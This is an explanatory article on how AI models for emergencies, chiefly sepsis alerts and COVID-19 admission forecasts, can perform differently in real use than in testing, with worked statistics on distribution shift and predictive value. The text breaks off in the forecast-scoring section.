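# Why AI models that pass testing can behave differently in real emergency operations

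## What a test measures and what an emergency adds

Hospitals, fire agencies, road authorities and emergency call centres use artificial intelligence (AI) models to warn of dangerous illness, forecast demand for beds, detect smoke, predict where a fire will spread, choose evacuation routes and recognise a cardiac arrest from what a caller says. Members of the public also ask language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, for help in emergencies. Some of these systems use machine learning, meaning they learn from data, while others are statistical formulas or fixed rules that people also call AI.

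An AI model for emergency use is normally tested before the emergency, on recorded data, on a benchmark or in a simulation, and its test performance is how well it does there. In real use, the patients, fires and traffic may differ from the test data, which statisticians call distribution shift. Real use also involves operators, the people who act on the model's output, such as nurses, dispatchers, fire captains, drivers and sometimes a frightened person with a phone.

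### What each kind of test holds fixed

Developers of medical models mostly test them on held-out records, the part of an archive not used for training. In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* (2021), Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues tested a model that predicted at triage, when staff sort arriving patients by urgency, whether Southampton General Hospital in England would admit each emergency department patient. They trained it on 40,309 visits, tested it on 37,367 later ones, and tested it again on 4,726 visits from the first weeks of the UK's COVID-19 lockdown.

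Splitting by date is a harder test than splitting at random because the test patients come later. But the records still come from the same hospital, with the same way of recording data, and from staff who had never seen the model's output. External validation, which means testing the finished model on records from another place or period, can change the hospital, but the staff still had not seen the model's output. It is hard to say how much this matters in practice because, as *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* points out, researchers have studied live performance far less than performance on old records.

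A public benchmark fixes the data, the correct answers and the scoring rule so that many teams can compare their models. It also fixes the set of disasters, which is easier to overlook. *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (2026) describes a competition in which every team scored far lower on two unseen disasters than on held-back data from familiar ones. The winner on the familiar disasters scored 0.513 there and 0.069 on the unseen ones. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.35, where 1 would mean the same order of teams and 0 no relation. Part of the drop may come from the contest's rules, which let teams submit up to 20 times a day against the same held-back data and tune their models to it. But *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response* (2025) reports a similar reversal on xView2, another damage benchmark. The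 model with the best score on the standard split did poorly when the researchers held out whole disasters, and a simpler method beat it.

There is much less evidence from actual use than from testing. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (2025) counts two formally documented operational deployments of satellite damage models, after a tornado outbreak in Mississippi and after the 2023 earthquake in Turkey. Other deployments have probably gone undocumented. By comparison, the first competition on xBD, the data set behind xView2, drew more than 2,000 submissions.

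A simulator can produce fires and traffic jams that no archive holds, at no risk to anyone, but whatever its builders wrote into it stays fixed. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) calls the mismatch between a simulation's output and real observations the "sim-to-real gap". Simulators often ignore friction, changing light, noise and sensor delays, and their data are usually clean and contain few rare events. One common remedy, domain randomisation, trains the model on many versions of the simulation with different lighting, textures or physical properties. This helps, but only with variation in the properties that developers thought to vary.

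An exercise tests real crews and equipment in the field, but without a real disaster. In CURSE'26, a drone exercise held in 2026, a damage model labelled buildings in imagery from eight flights and reached a micro F1 score of 0.834. (F1 combines the share of real cases found with the share of positive labels that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 1; "micro" means pooled over all classes.) *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (2026) acknowledges that nobody ran the system on imagery of an actual disaster, so the exercise could not test the full range of damage classes. The score is decent evidence that the drones, the image processing and the model work together, but it doesn't show how well the model grades damage from a real disaster.

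### Accuracy depends on how common the event is

Sensitivity is the share of real events that a model flags, and specificity is the share of non-events that it leaves unflagged. An operator sees the model's alerts but doesn't directly see either of these rates. The share of alerts that are correct is the positive predictive value.

Suppose a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity assesses 1,000 cases in each of two situations that differ only in how many of the cases are real.

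| Per 1,000 cases | 7% are real | 2% are real |
|---|---|---|
| Real events flagged | 56 | 16 |
| Real events missed | 14 | 4 |
| Non-events flagged | 93 | 98 |
| Non-events left unflagged | 837 | 882 |
| Total alerts | 149 | 114 |
| Positive predictive value | 38% | 14% |

With $\pi$ for the share of cases that are real, the general rule is

$$\text{positive predictive value}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi}{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\pi)}.$$

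The model is the same in both columns, and the alert burden (the number of alerts staff must handle) falls slightly. But a nurse who used to see fewer than two false alarms for every correct alert now sees six, and may reasonably start to trust the model less.

The same effect can also make a model look better while it gets worse. Duckworth's team used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen real case gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-case. A change in how common the event is does not by itself change the AUROC. The model's AUROC fell from 0.856 before the pandemic to 0.826 during lockdown, a small but statistically significant loss. Over the same weeks, its average precision, roughly its positive predictive value averaged over possible alert thresholds, rose. Duckworth and colleagues explain that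 this happened because a much larger share of the people who still came to the hospital needed admission. When the researchers fixed sensitivity at 75%, the decline showed up as more false alarms among patients whom the hospital sent home.

### The limit on what a test score can show

Let $f$ be the model, $X$ its inputs, $Y$ the true outcome and $\ell$ a loss, a number that is larger when the prediction is worse. Write $P$ for the distribution of cases in the test and $Q$ for the distribution in use. The test score is an average over $P$, and the result that matters is an average over $Q$:

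$$L_P=\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(f(X),Y)],\qquad L_Q=\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(f(X),Y)].$$

An analyst can sometimes get from one to the other by reweighting. With $p$ and $q$ for the two densities,

$$L_Q=\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\frac{q(X,Y)}{p(X,Y)}\;\ell(f(X),Y)\right],\quad\text{provided } p(x,y)>0 \text{ wherever } q(x,y)>0.$$

Suppose people over 80 make up 10% of the test records and 40% of the patients in an emergency. Reweighting the test results to match the emergency counts each of theirs four times and everybody else's two-thirds of a time. This fails if the emergency brings patients with a disease that no test record contains, because calculating the weight would require dividing by zero and there is no test result to apply it to. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) states formally that where new cases fall outside the range of the old ones, the expected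 outcome implied by the old data is arbitrary. The paper also derives an error bound that still holds in such cases, by pairing new cases with nearby old ones and assuming that the model and the loss change smoothly between them. However, estimating the bound requires labelled cases from the new situation, which an agency does not have before the emergency.

Even when the test data includes some patients like those in the emergency, there may be too few for a reliable estimate. If ten test patients out of 1,000 have to represent half of the patients in an emergency, each gets a weight of 50, and one wrong prediction among the ten moves the estimated error rate by five percentage points. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) notes that standard reweighting can be unstable in finite samples for this kind of reason. Practitioners often cap the extreme weights, as *Between Resolution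 Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) does at the 5th and 95th percentiles. Capping makes the estimate more stable by reducing the influence of the test patients who most resemble the emergency patients.

### Changes in inputs, in frequency and in what the inputs mean

The formula is hard to apply in practice because the weights depend on outcomes in the emergency, which nobody knows in advance. Analysts therefore assume that something has stayed the same, and which assumption is reasonable depends on what has changed.

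Under covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the outcome stays the same. *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation* (2026) explains that the analyst then needs only the ratio $q(x)/p(x)$, which can be estimated from inputs alone. The inputs changed greatly during the British lockdown. Emergency attendances in the UK fell by 57% in April 2020, and in Southampton fewer people walked in, fewer had wounds and the average patient was older. Hospitals' own practices also change the inputs. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicted deaths among 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Changes in how often one hospital ran two common blood tests lowered the model's AUROC by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. The study found no shift across the pandemic period as a whole, but a rolling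 14-day window detected one in April 2020, so averaging over a long period can hide a short emergency.

Label shift is a change in how common an event is, while events and non-events each look the same as before. If a storm floods a call centre with reports of fallen trees, calls about cardiac arrest sound as they always did but make up a smaller share of the total, so positive predictive value drops, as in the table. The analyst corrects for label shift by reweighting the classes. This assumes that the appearance of each class stays fixed, which suits a disease that produces its own symptoms. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) gives weather as a counterexample, because today's atmosphere leads to tomorrow's rain rather than the reverse. Wildfire spread seems to resemble weather in this respect. Even for a disease, the assumption fails if the case mix changes, say from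 severe to mild illness, because sensitivity then changes too.

Concept shift, or concept drift, is a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) gives an example from traffic signals, where the same count of vehicles in each lane can lead to very different traffic a few minutes later. We would expect this in an evacuation, where most drivers head the same way. Reweighting the old data by inputs can't correct for concept shift, because the old outcomes no longer match those inputs. The correction requires outcomes from $Q$, which is one reason hospitals run silent trials, in which the model operates live but staff don't see its output.

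Real emergencies mix these changes, which makes them hard to label. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* classes the pandemic's effect on hospital census models as concept drift, but it describes more high-risk patients and fewer mild ones, which fits a change in inputs at least as well. *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models* says that data collection, case mix and clinical decisions all changed at the same time. Duckworth's team could not tell whether their model was being used on more of the patients it had always performed badly on, or whether the relation it had learned no longer held.

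Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, offer a way to apportion the blame afterwards. Let $r_P(x)$ and $r_Q(x)$ be the model's average loss on cases with inputs $x$ under each distribution, and let $S$ be a distribution concentrated on inputs that are common in both. Then

$$L_Q-L_P=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[r_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[r_P]}_{\text{more of the hard familiar cases}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[r_Q-r_P]}_{\text{changed outcome relation}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[r_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[r_Q]}_{\text{new or rare cases}}.$$

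Each term calls for a different repair. Reweighting the training data can help with hard familiar cases. A changed relation between inputs and outcomes may need fresh outcome data or different inputs, and new cases need new data. The middle term can compare the two distributions only on inputs they share. The method also requires some labelled cases from $Q$, so it can diagnose a failure only after it has happened.

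### What operations add besides new data

Everything so far assumes that the inputs arrive, the model runs and someone reads the result. In *Opportunities for Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Management*, published by Domestic Preparedness, Alex Hagen and Jonathan Barr write that whether AI will generalise to the next emergency is one of the biggest open questions, and that responders need better-than-average networks in places that are remote or already destroyed. Researchers have rarely tested AI under such conditions. Shams reviewed 27 articles and reports in *Can AI Replace Human Stakeholders in Emergency Management?* and found that most were conceptual or based on simulation, and few looked at AI during simultaneous disasters or with communications damaged. That review is small, selective and by a doctoral student, so it is weak evidence on its own.

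*AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026), from the US research organisation RAND, gives the broadest picture of what agencies can buy. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the researchers searched the web, company databases and conference exhibitor lists, partly with language models, and narrowed 1,892 candidates to 1,179 AI-enabled products from 717 companies, all with US headquarters. A language model gathered each product's features from public sources, a model from another provider checked them, and seven analysts reviewed a random sample of 240 products. The analysts judged whether each classification was plausible given the public evidence, but did not independently verify the vendors' claims. RAND states that it did not observe how the products perform and that a record of wide deployment is not evidence of performance.

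About 78% of the products need a continuous online connection, 11% tolerate interruptions, and 10% work fully offline. The researchers inferred some of these classifications from documentation, so the figures should not be read as results of disconnection tests. They are still striking for products sold for use in disasters. Most cloud products also stop working if the vendor's servers go down, even when the local network is working.

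Inputs can fail as well as connections. According to Jensen and colleagues, 44% of products need staff to keep entering or streaming data, and 48% need a file, a prompt or a location at each use. Staff already overloaded by the emergency have to do this work, and when they fall behind, the model runs on late or missing inputs. Some 68% of the companies do not advertise round-the-clock technical help. Coordination between organisations is among the tasks that the market serves worst, although a large emergency usually involves several agencies, each with its own records and understanding of the situation.

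People also respond to the model's output, and their response changes the data. If an app sends ten thousand drivers down a clear road, that road becomes congested. If a correct alert leads a doctor to treat a patient early, the illness may never develop, and the record will show a false alarm. In the notation above, this feedback effect means that $Q$ depends on $f$. Records from before the model was introduced cannot contain this effect.

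### Three ways for a tested model to fall short

The simplest result is that the model becomes less accurate in the emergency ($L_Q$ is worse than $L_P$) because the cases, the inputs or their meaning have changed. Researchers can measure this once they have outcomes from the emergency.

A model can also stay accurate while operators do not use its output as its designers expected. A dispatcher may distrust a correct alert, receive it after deciding what to do, or have no ambulance to send. Neither $L_P$ nor $L_Q$ measures these problems, because both score only the prediction. Detecting them requires measuring what people did and what happened to the patient, the driver or the town.

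Sometimes the model does what its builders designed it to do, but that is no longer the right aim. A route planner may correctly minimise average travel time on a day when the priority is to empty one valley before the fire reaches its only road. The fault then lies in $\ell$, the definition of a good answer. Retraining on data from the emergency would restore lost accuracy, but here it would only make the planner better at minimising average travel time.

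## Sepsis alerts when COVID-19 filled the hospitals

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and about a third of patients who die in US hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague, so many hospitals run software that checks patients' records around the clock and alerts staff when sepsis looks likely. Epic Systems builds one widely used version, the Epic Sepsis Model, into its electronic health record. In April 2020, a few weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off because nurses were getting too many. However, the published evidence doesn't quite show that the model failed in the emergency.

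### From a score to an alert

The first version of the model, released in 2018, is a penalised logistic regression. This is a statistical formula, whose weights Epic fitted to about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Such a formula has the general form

$$\text{score}=\frac{100}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1x_1+\cdots+b_kx_k)}},$$

where each $x$ is an item from the patient's record, such as a vital sign, a laboratory result, a medication or an existing illness, and each $b$ is a fixed weight. "Penalised" means that the fitting procedure kept the weights small so that they would not follow chance patterns in the data. The software recalculated the score every 15 minutes.

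Karandeep Singh, who headed the Michigan committee that oversees such models, explains in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the score is the percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. Michigan sent an alert on its inpatient wards when the score reached 6, and many other hospitals used 5 or 6. Even if the scores were exactly right, a patient with a score of 6 would have a 94% chance of not developing sepsis in that window. Each hospital chose its own threshold. A lower threshold produces more alerts, while a higher one may miss patients (MedCity News, 2021).

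### Michigan's test on records from before the pandemic

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, where 0.5 means the scores rank patients no better than chance. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019 and found an AUROC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). With the alert threshold at 6, the model produced alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%).

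These counts imply that 843 of the stays with alerts involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. The model flagged 33% of the stays with sepsis and 17% of the stays without it, so an alert gave a nurse some information, but not much to act on. Staff would have had even more work if they reassessed a patient at every alert. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that they would then have had to evaluate 109 patients to find one who would develop sepsis within four hours.

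An alert is most useful when staff have not already noticed the problem. Of the patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, meaning before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. The model missed another 1,709 patients, of whom 60% got antibiotics in time and about 680 did not. It therefore flagged about one in five of the roughly 870 patients whom staff were late in treating.

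All of these records date from before COVID-19, so the pandemic did not cause the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. The model was already performing poorly at Michigan when the pandemic began in 2020.

### The dispute over what counts as sepsis and when it starts

Much of the gap comes from how Epic and the University of Michigan defined a correct prediction. In Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. Epic also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Michigan used the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) surveillance criteria, together with diagnostic codes backed by measured signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. Michigan also excluded scores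 from after a clinician had intervened.

The timing matters because antibiotics were among the model's inputs. If a doctor suspects sepsis at two o'clock and orders antibiotics, the antibiotics may raise the score at a quarter past two, and a test that counts this score credits the model for the doctor's suspicion. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study that supports this worry, in which the model could not tell high-risk from low-risk patients before they received treatment. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds* describes another study in which the model similarly seemed to predict sepsis long after clinicians had recognised it and acted.

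The choice of sepsis definition alone can change the result. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's model, released in 2022, on 198,494 patient encounters and scored the same predictions against three standard definitions. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition US hospitals use for quality reporting, 0.89 under the one most common in research and 0.85 under the CDC's. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides disagreed about the definition and timing of sepsis. But he considered Epic's definition imprecise and of little clinical meaning. For an early warning system this seems right, because a warning that comes when doctors are already giving antibiotics is too late to be useful.

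Epic replied that Michigan had tested a hypothetical configuration without the tuning that a hospital should do first, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said a threshold of 6 suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while ward nurses and doctors would need a higher one. It also said the model had flagged the 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

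The advice about nurses is sensible. A higher threshold would have meant fewer alerts, but it could not have reduced the 67% of cases missed, since every patient with a score below 6 is also below any higher threshold. The threshold also doesn't affect the AUROC, which is calculated from the scores themselves. The configuration wasn't very hypothetical either, since 6 was within Epic's recommended range and Michigan used it on its wards. To identify the 183 patients, the model flagged about 38 times as many stays. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much work an alert creates and how much an earlier dose of antibiotics helps. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated its system with a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths, but an association doesn't establish that the alerts caused the reduction.

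### Fewer patients and more alerts

In the first weeks of the pandemic, US hospitals cancelled planned operations to make room, so they held fewer patients than usual. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) measured how sepsis alerts changed during this period in four health systems, in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri. They aligned the hospitals' records by the date of the first COVID-19 case and, for every hospital, counted an alert when a patient's score reached 6, with at most one alert per patient per day. The totals are therefore standardised and may differ from the number of alerts that staff in each hospital received.

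| Week starting, in days from first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The study mainly compares the weeks starting 21 days before and 21 days after the first case. The number of patients fell by 35%, while daily alerts rose by 43%, from an average of about 40 per hospital to about 57 across the 24 hospitals. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. That share rose fairly consistently at larger hospitals, while smaller ones varied more.

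In the first two weeks after the first case, the number of patients fell by 30% while alerts rose by only 13%, which suggests that the share of patients with alerts went up mainly because there were fewer patients without them. Over the following week, the number of patients barely changed but alerts rose by 31%, which is consistent with the arrival of many seriously ill patients.

The cancellations alone could have raised the share of patients with alerts to at most 14%. That would be the share if none of the 3,525 patients missing from the later count had an alert, leaving the original 953 alerts spread over 6,634 patients. The actual share was 21%. The rest of the increase in the share, and all of the increase in total alerts, must have come from new patients with high scores or higher scores among the patients who stayed.

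### How an unchanged model can produce more alerts

A change in case mix can raise the share of patients flagged even if the model treats each kind of patient the same way as before. Suppose it flags 5% of patients with mild illness and 45% of those with severe illness, both before and during the surge. If severe cases rise from 10% to 40% of patients, the overall share flagged rises from 9% to 21%. The 9% and 21% come from the study, and the other numbers are invented to match them.

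| | Before the surge | During the surge |
|---|---|---|
| Mild patients | 900 | 390 |
| Severe patients | 100 | 260 |
| Alerts among mild patients | 45 | 19.5 |
| Alerts among severe patients | 45 | 117 |
| Total alerts | 90 of 1,000 patients (9%) | about 137 of 650 patients (21%) |

Alerts rise by 52% in the example, compared with 43% in the real hospitals, only because the example uses rounded shares. The shares in the study rose from 9.4% to 20.5%, a slightly smaller increase than the example's 9% to 21%. Combined with the 35% fall in patients, that smaller increase gives a 43% rise in alerts.

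The example can also show how the accuracy of the alerts might change. Suppose that 10% of alerts for mild patients and 30% of alerts for severe patients are correct, again in both periods. Before the surge, 18 of the 90 alerts are correct, or 20%. During it, about 37 of the 137 are correct, or 27%. Although a larger share of alerts is correct, nurses already caring for a much sicker ward now also face about 100 false alarms, up from 72, and twice as many patients who have sepsis.

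### Did the model fail?

Two publications explain Michigan's decision differently, although Singh is an author of both. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a July 2021 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues wrote that the hospital had to deactivate the model because of "spurious alerting". They attributed this to changes in the patient population that altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Before COVID-19, a high fever in a hospital patient was a reasonable sign of a bacterial infection, but in April 2020 it was often a sign of the virus. Their explanation is concept shift, and it implies that the alerts had become less accurate.

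Wong and colleagues are more cautious in the 24-hospital study, published four months later. They state that they did not evaluate the model's accuracy. They write that cancelled operations and sicker remaining patients can explain the higher share of patients with alerts, and they mention dataset shift only as a possible contributor. They add that even accurate alerts can disrupt care when resources are short. More than a quarter of the patients hospitalised in the first wave of COVID-19 needed a transfer to intensive care or died, so probably many of the patients with high scores were in real danger.

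The letter's explanation is plausible, but the letter gives no figures for the alerts' accuracy during the surge. To test it, someone would have to check the records of patients with alerts in March and April 2020 to see who had sepsis, then compare the result with the same hospitals a few months earlier. They would also have to decide whether severe COVID-19 counts as sepsis. A viral infection that damages the organs fits the general definition, so an alert for such a patient may be correct. But as Wong and colleagues note, many hospitals built their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infection, and antibiotics do not treat a virus, so a correct alert could still lead a nurse to start the wrong routine.

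Indirect evidence suggests that the model got worse at ranking patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The model's first version performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish in people who are already very sick. The study compared hospitals and didn't follow any of them through a surge, so it can only suggest how the model performs when one hospital's patients become sicker.

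Dutta and colleagues found a similar pattern within one health system, using the second version and the research definition. The AUROC was 0.95 among patients whom triage staff classed as less urgent and 0.74 among those who needed immediate care. Average precision was 0.04 in the less urgent group and 0.34 in the immediate-care group, because sepsis was much more common among the sickest patients. If the first version behaved similarly in 2020, the surge made it worse at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it, but increased the share of its alerts that were correct. Duckworth's team saw the same combination in Southampton's admission model during the British lockdown.

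The alerting system seems to have stopped being workable, but nobody has published the measurements needed to say whether its predictions became less accurate. Singh said nurses reported a level of alerts that felt untenable. Even before the surge, false alarms took time to check, and an interviewee told MedCity News that the alerts also caused moral distress among nurses, who wondered each time whether they were failing the patient.

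Michigan paused the alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, at about the time their volume rose. The nurses' complaints were enough for it to act without settling the cause of the increase or counting correct and incorrect alerts. An automatic count of all alerts could have given the same warning, since that number is available the same day, while a sepsis diagnosis may take much longer to confirm. The pause could have harmed any patients who depended on the alerts for timely treatment, but neither the letter nor the 24-hospital study reports whether sepsis care changed while the alerts were off.

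### The newer models

Studies of the first version have kept giving weak and inconsistent results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations with AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Researchers at Northwell Health, a hospital system in New York, pooled 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026). According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, the studies covered 2.3 million patients at 34 sites, and the pooled AUROC for the sepsis model was 0.65, below the range Epic had reported. Epic answered that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models. That is a fair objection to judging the current product by the 0.65 figure, but more than 100 health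 care organisations were still using the first sepsis model in August 2025.

The second version uses gradient-boosted trees, a machine-learning method that adds up the results of many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the previous ones. Hospitals can adjust it to their own past records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems between August 2023 and March 2025. The second version sent the live alerts while the first ran silently on the same patients. The second version did better at every site, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. Its AUROCs were still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis.

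The table shows how much the results varied when the researchers set each site's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Share of encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold needed | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
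| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan but at none of the other sites, so a hospital cannot just copy another's threshold. The model also performed worse at the two sites with only large referral hospitals, which treat more complicated patients. It cannot make reliable predictions in the first hour without a blood count. The researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour before having a blood count, and these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. A crowded emergency department might well take longer to draw and process blood, although the researchers did not test this.

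Staff would still have to handle between 21 and 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis in the following 12 hours. Wong and colleagues suggest silencing repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make them more accurate. The study did not measure whether patients were more likely to survive. Some staff may also have ordered cultures and antibiotics in response to the alerts. The study's definition of sepsis depends on those orders, so this could inflate the measured accuracy. However, sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels at all four sites, which suggests the effect was small.

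Dutta's team avoided the problem with a silent trial at Mass General Brigham, one of the systems in the 2020 alert study. At a threshold of 9, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases under the research definition, typically 3.4 hours ahead, and about 11% of flagged encounters involved sepsis. The researchers detected no drift in accuracy from March to August 2024. Neither this trial nor the four-system study included a surge like the first wave of COVID-19, so the second version remains untested in those conditions.

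Sepsis Watch, a machine-learning model from Duke Health in North Carolina, may be an exception to the pattern of sepsis models performing poorly at new hospitals. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 encounters at the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The data came from 2020 and 2021, so the pandemic as well as the new setting made this a difficult test. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 across four sites, much higher than that of the first Epic model at Michigan before the pandemic.

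This is good evidence that a sepsis model can remain accurate at another hospital system during a pandemic, but weaker evidence about a surge. Sepsis that begins outside the hospital seems easier to predict than sepsis that develops on a ward, and emergency departments mostly treat the first kind. Pooling two years of results can also hide a few bad weeks. Average precision was only 0.18 to 0.25, so even this model would send staff to many patients without sepsis, and AUROC doesn't measure whether staff would have time to see them all.

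## Forecasting hospital admissions for surge planning

A hospital manager preparing for a surge needs to know how many patients will arrive and when. During COVID-19, dozens of teams forecast the course of the US epidemic a few weeks ahead. Their forecasts are in a public archive, so researchers can check how accurate they were in the weeks when hospitals most needed them.

### What planners decide, and how early

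According to the CDC's *Behind the Model*, hospitals used admissions forecasts to buy supplies and equipment, schedule planned operations and arrange extra staff. These decisions need different amounts of notice. A hospital can postpone an operation a day or two beforehand, though this is hard on the patient. Ordering equipment or finding temporary nurses probably takes weeks. NHS England's *FDP Product Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2025), which covers a forecasting tool for English hospitals, records strong support among operational staff for daily forecasts about three weeks ahead.

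Small forecasting errors matter because hospitals have few spare beds. The National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026) puts average bed occupancy in England at 92%, and the average stay of a patient admitted through accident and emergency (A&E) at 8.1 days. At that occupancy, a hospital with 500 beds has 40 free. If it admits five more patients a day than forecast, and they stay the average time, the extra patients will eventually fill about 40 beds.

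Some of the better-performing hospitals the auditors visited switched beds between planned and emergency patients as demand changed. They also spread extra winter beds across existing wards, which avoids opening and staffing a new ward at the peak. A hospital that can do this needs less notice, so it depends less on a forecast three weeks ahead.

### How the Forecast Hub combined many forecasts

Academic researchers launched the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020, with support from the CDC, to collect weekly forecasts from universities, companies and government bodies. Each team submits a range of possible values, expressed as quantiles. The 0.975 quantile, for example, is a number that the real value should exceed only 2.5% of the time. The Hub combines the submissions into one forecast, called an ensemble, by taking the median of the teams' values at each quantile. If five teams put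 the 0.975 quantile for a state's admissions at 280, 290, 300, 350 and 900, the ensemble's value is 300, so the extreme forecast of 900 has little effect.

The teams used two broad kinds of model. Statistical models extend patterns in past data, and some teams combined them with machine learning. Transmission models simulate how people infect each other, fall ill and recover. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 26 models of both kinds, including four ensembles and two deliberately simple reference models. Seven of the 26 used data on hospitalisations and seven used data on people's movements. Only three assumed that social distancing or other behaviour would change during the forecast period. The Hub's results are therefore not a test of machine learning alone.

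### Scoring a range of values

Interval coverage is how often the real value falls inside the range a forecast gave. If a forecaster publishes a 95% interval for each of the 50 states, 47 or 48 of them should contain the number that the state eventually reports. A forecaster could achieve this with absurdly wide intervals, so researchers also use the weighted interval score, which penalises both wide intervals and misses. For a single interval from $L$ to $U$ and a real value $y$, *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation* (2025) gives a formula equivalent to

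$$\text{interval score}=(U-L)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(L-y,\,0)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-U,\,0),$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of outcomes that should fall outside the interval, 0.05 for a 95% interval. Lower scores are better.

Suppose the 95% interval for a hospital is 200 to 300 admissions and 340 patients arrive. The interval's width adds 100 points and each of the 40 patients above the interval adds 40, for a total of 1,700. A wider forecast of 150 to 400 would have contained the actual number and scored only 250.

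The weighted interval score combines several such intervals with the error of the median forecast. It first multiplies each interval's score by $\alpha/2$, which turns the 1,700 into 42.5 and the 250 into 6.25. Each patient outside an interval then adds one point, whatever the interval's level.

### Cases, admissions and deaths

The case forecasts did worst. Lopez's team examined about 9.7 million case forecasts that 24 teams made between summer 2020 and December 2021 for one to four weeks ahead. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, fewer than half of the ensemble's 95% prediction intervals for states and territories contained the reported number of cases, even one week ahead. Coverage fell below 50% again as the Delta and Omicron waves grew.

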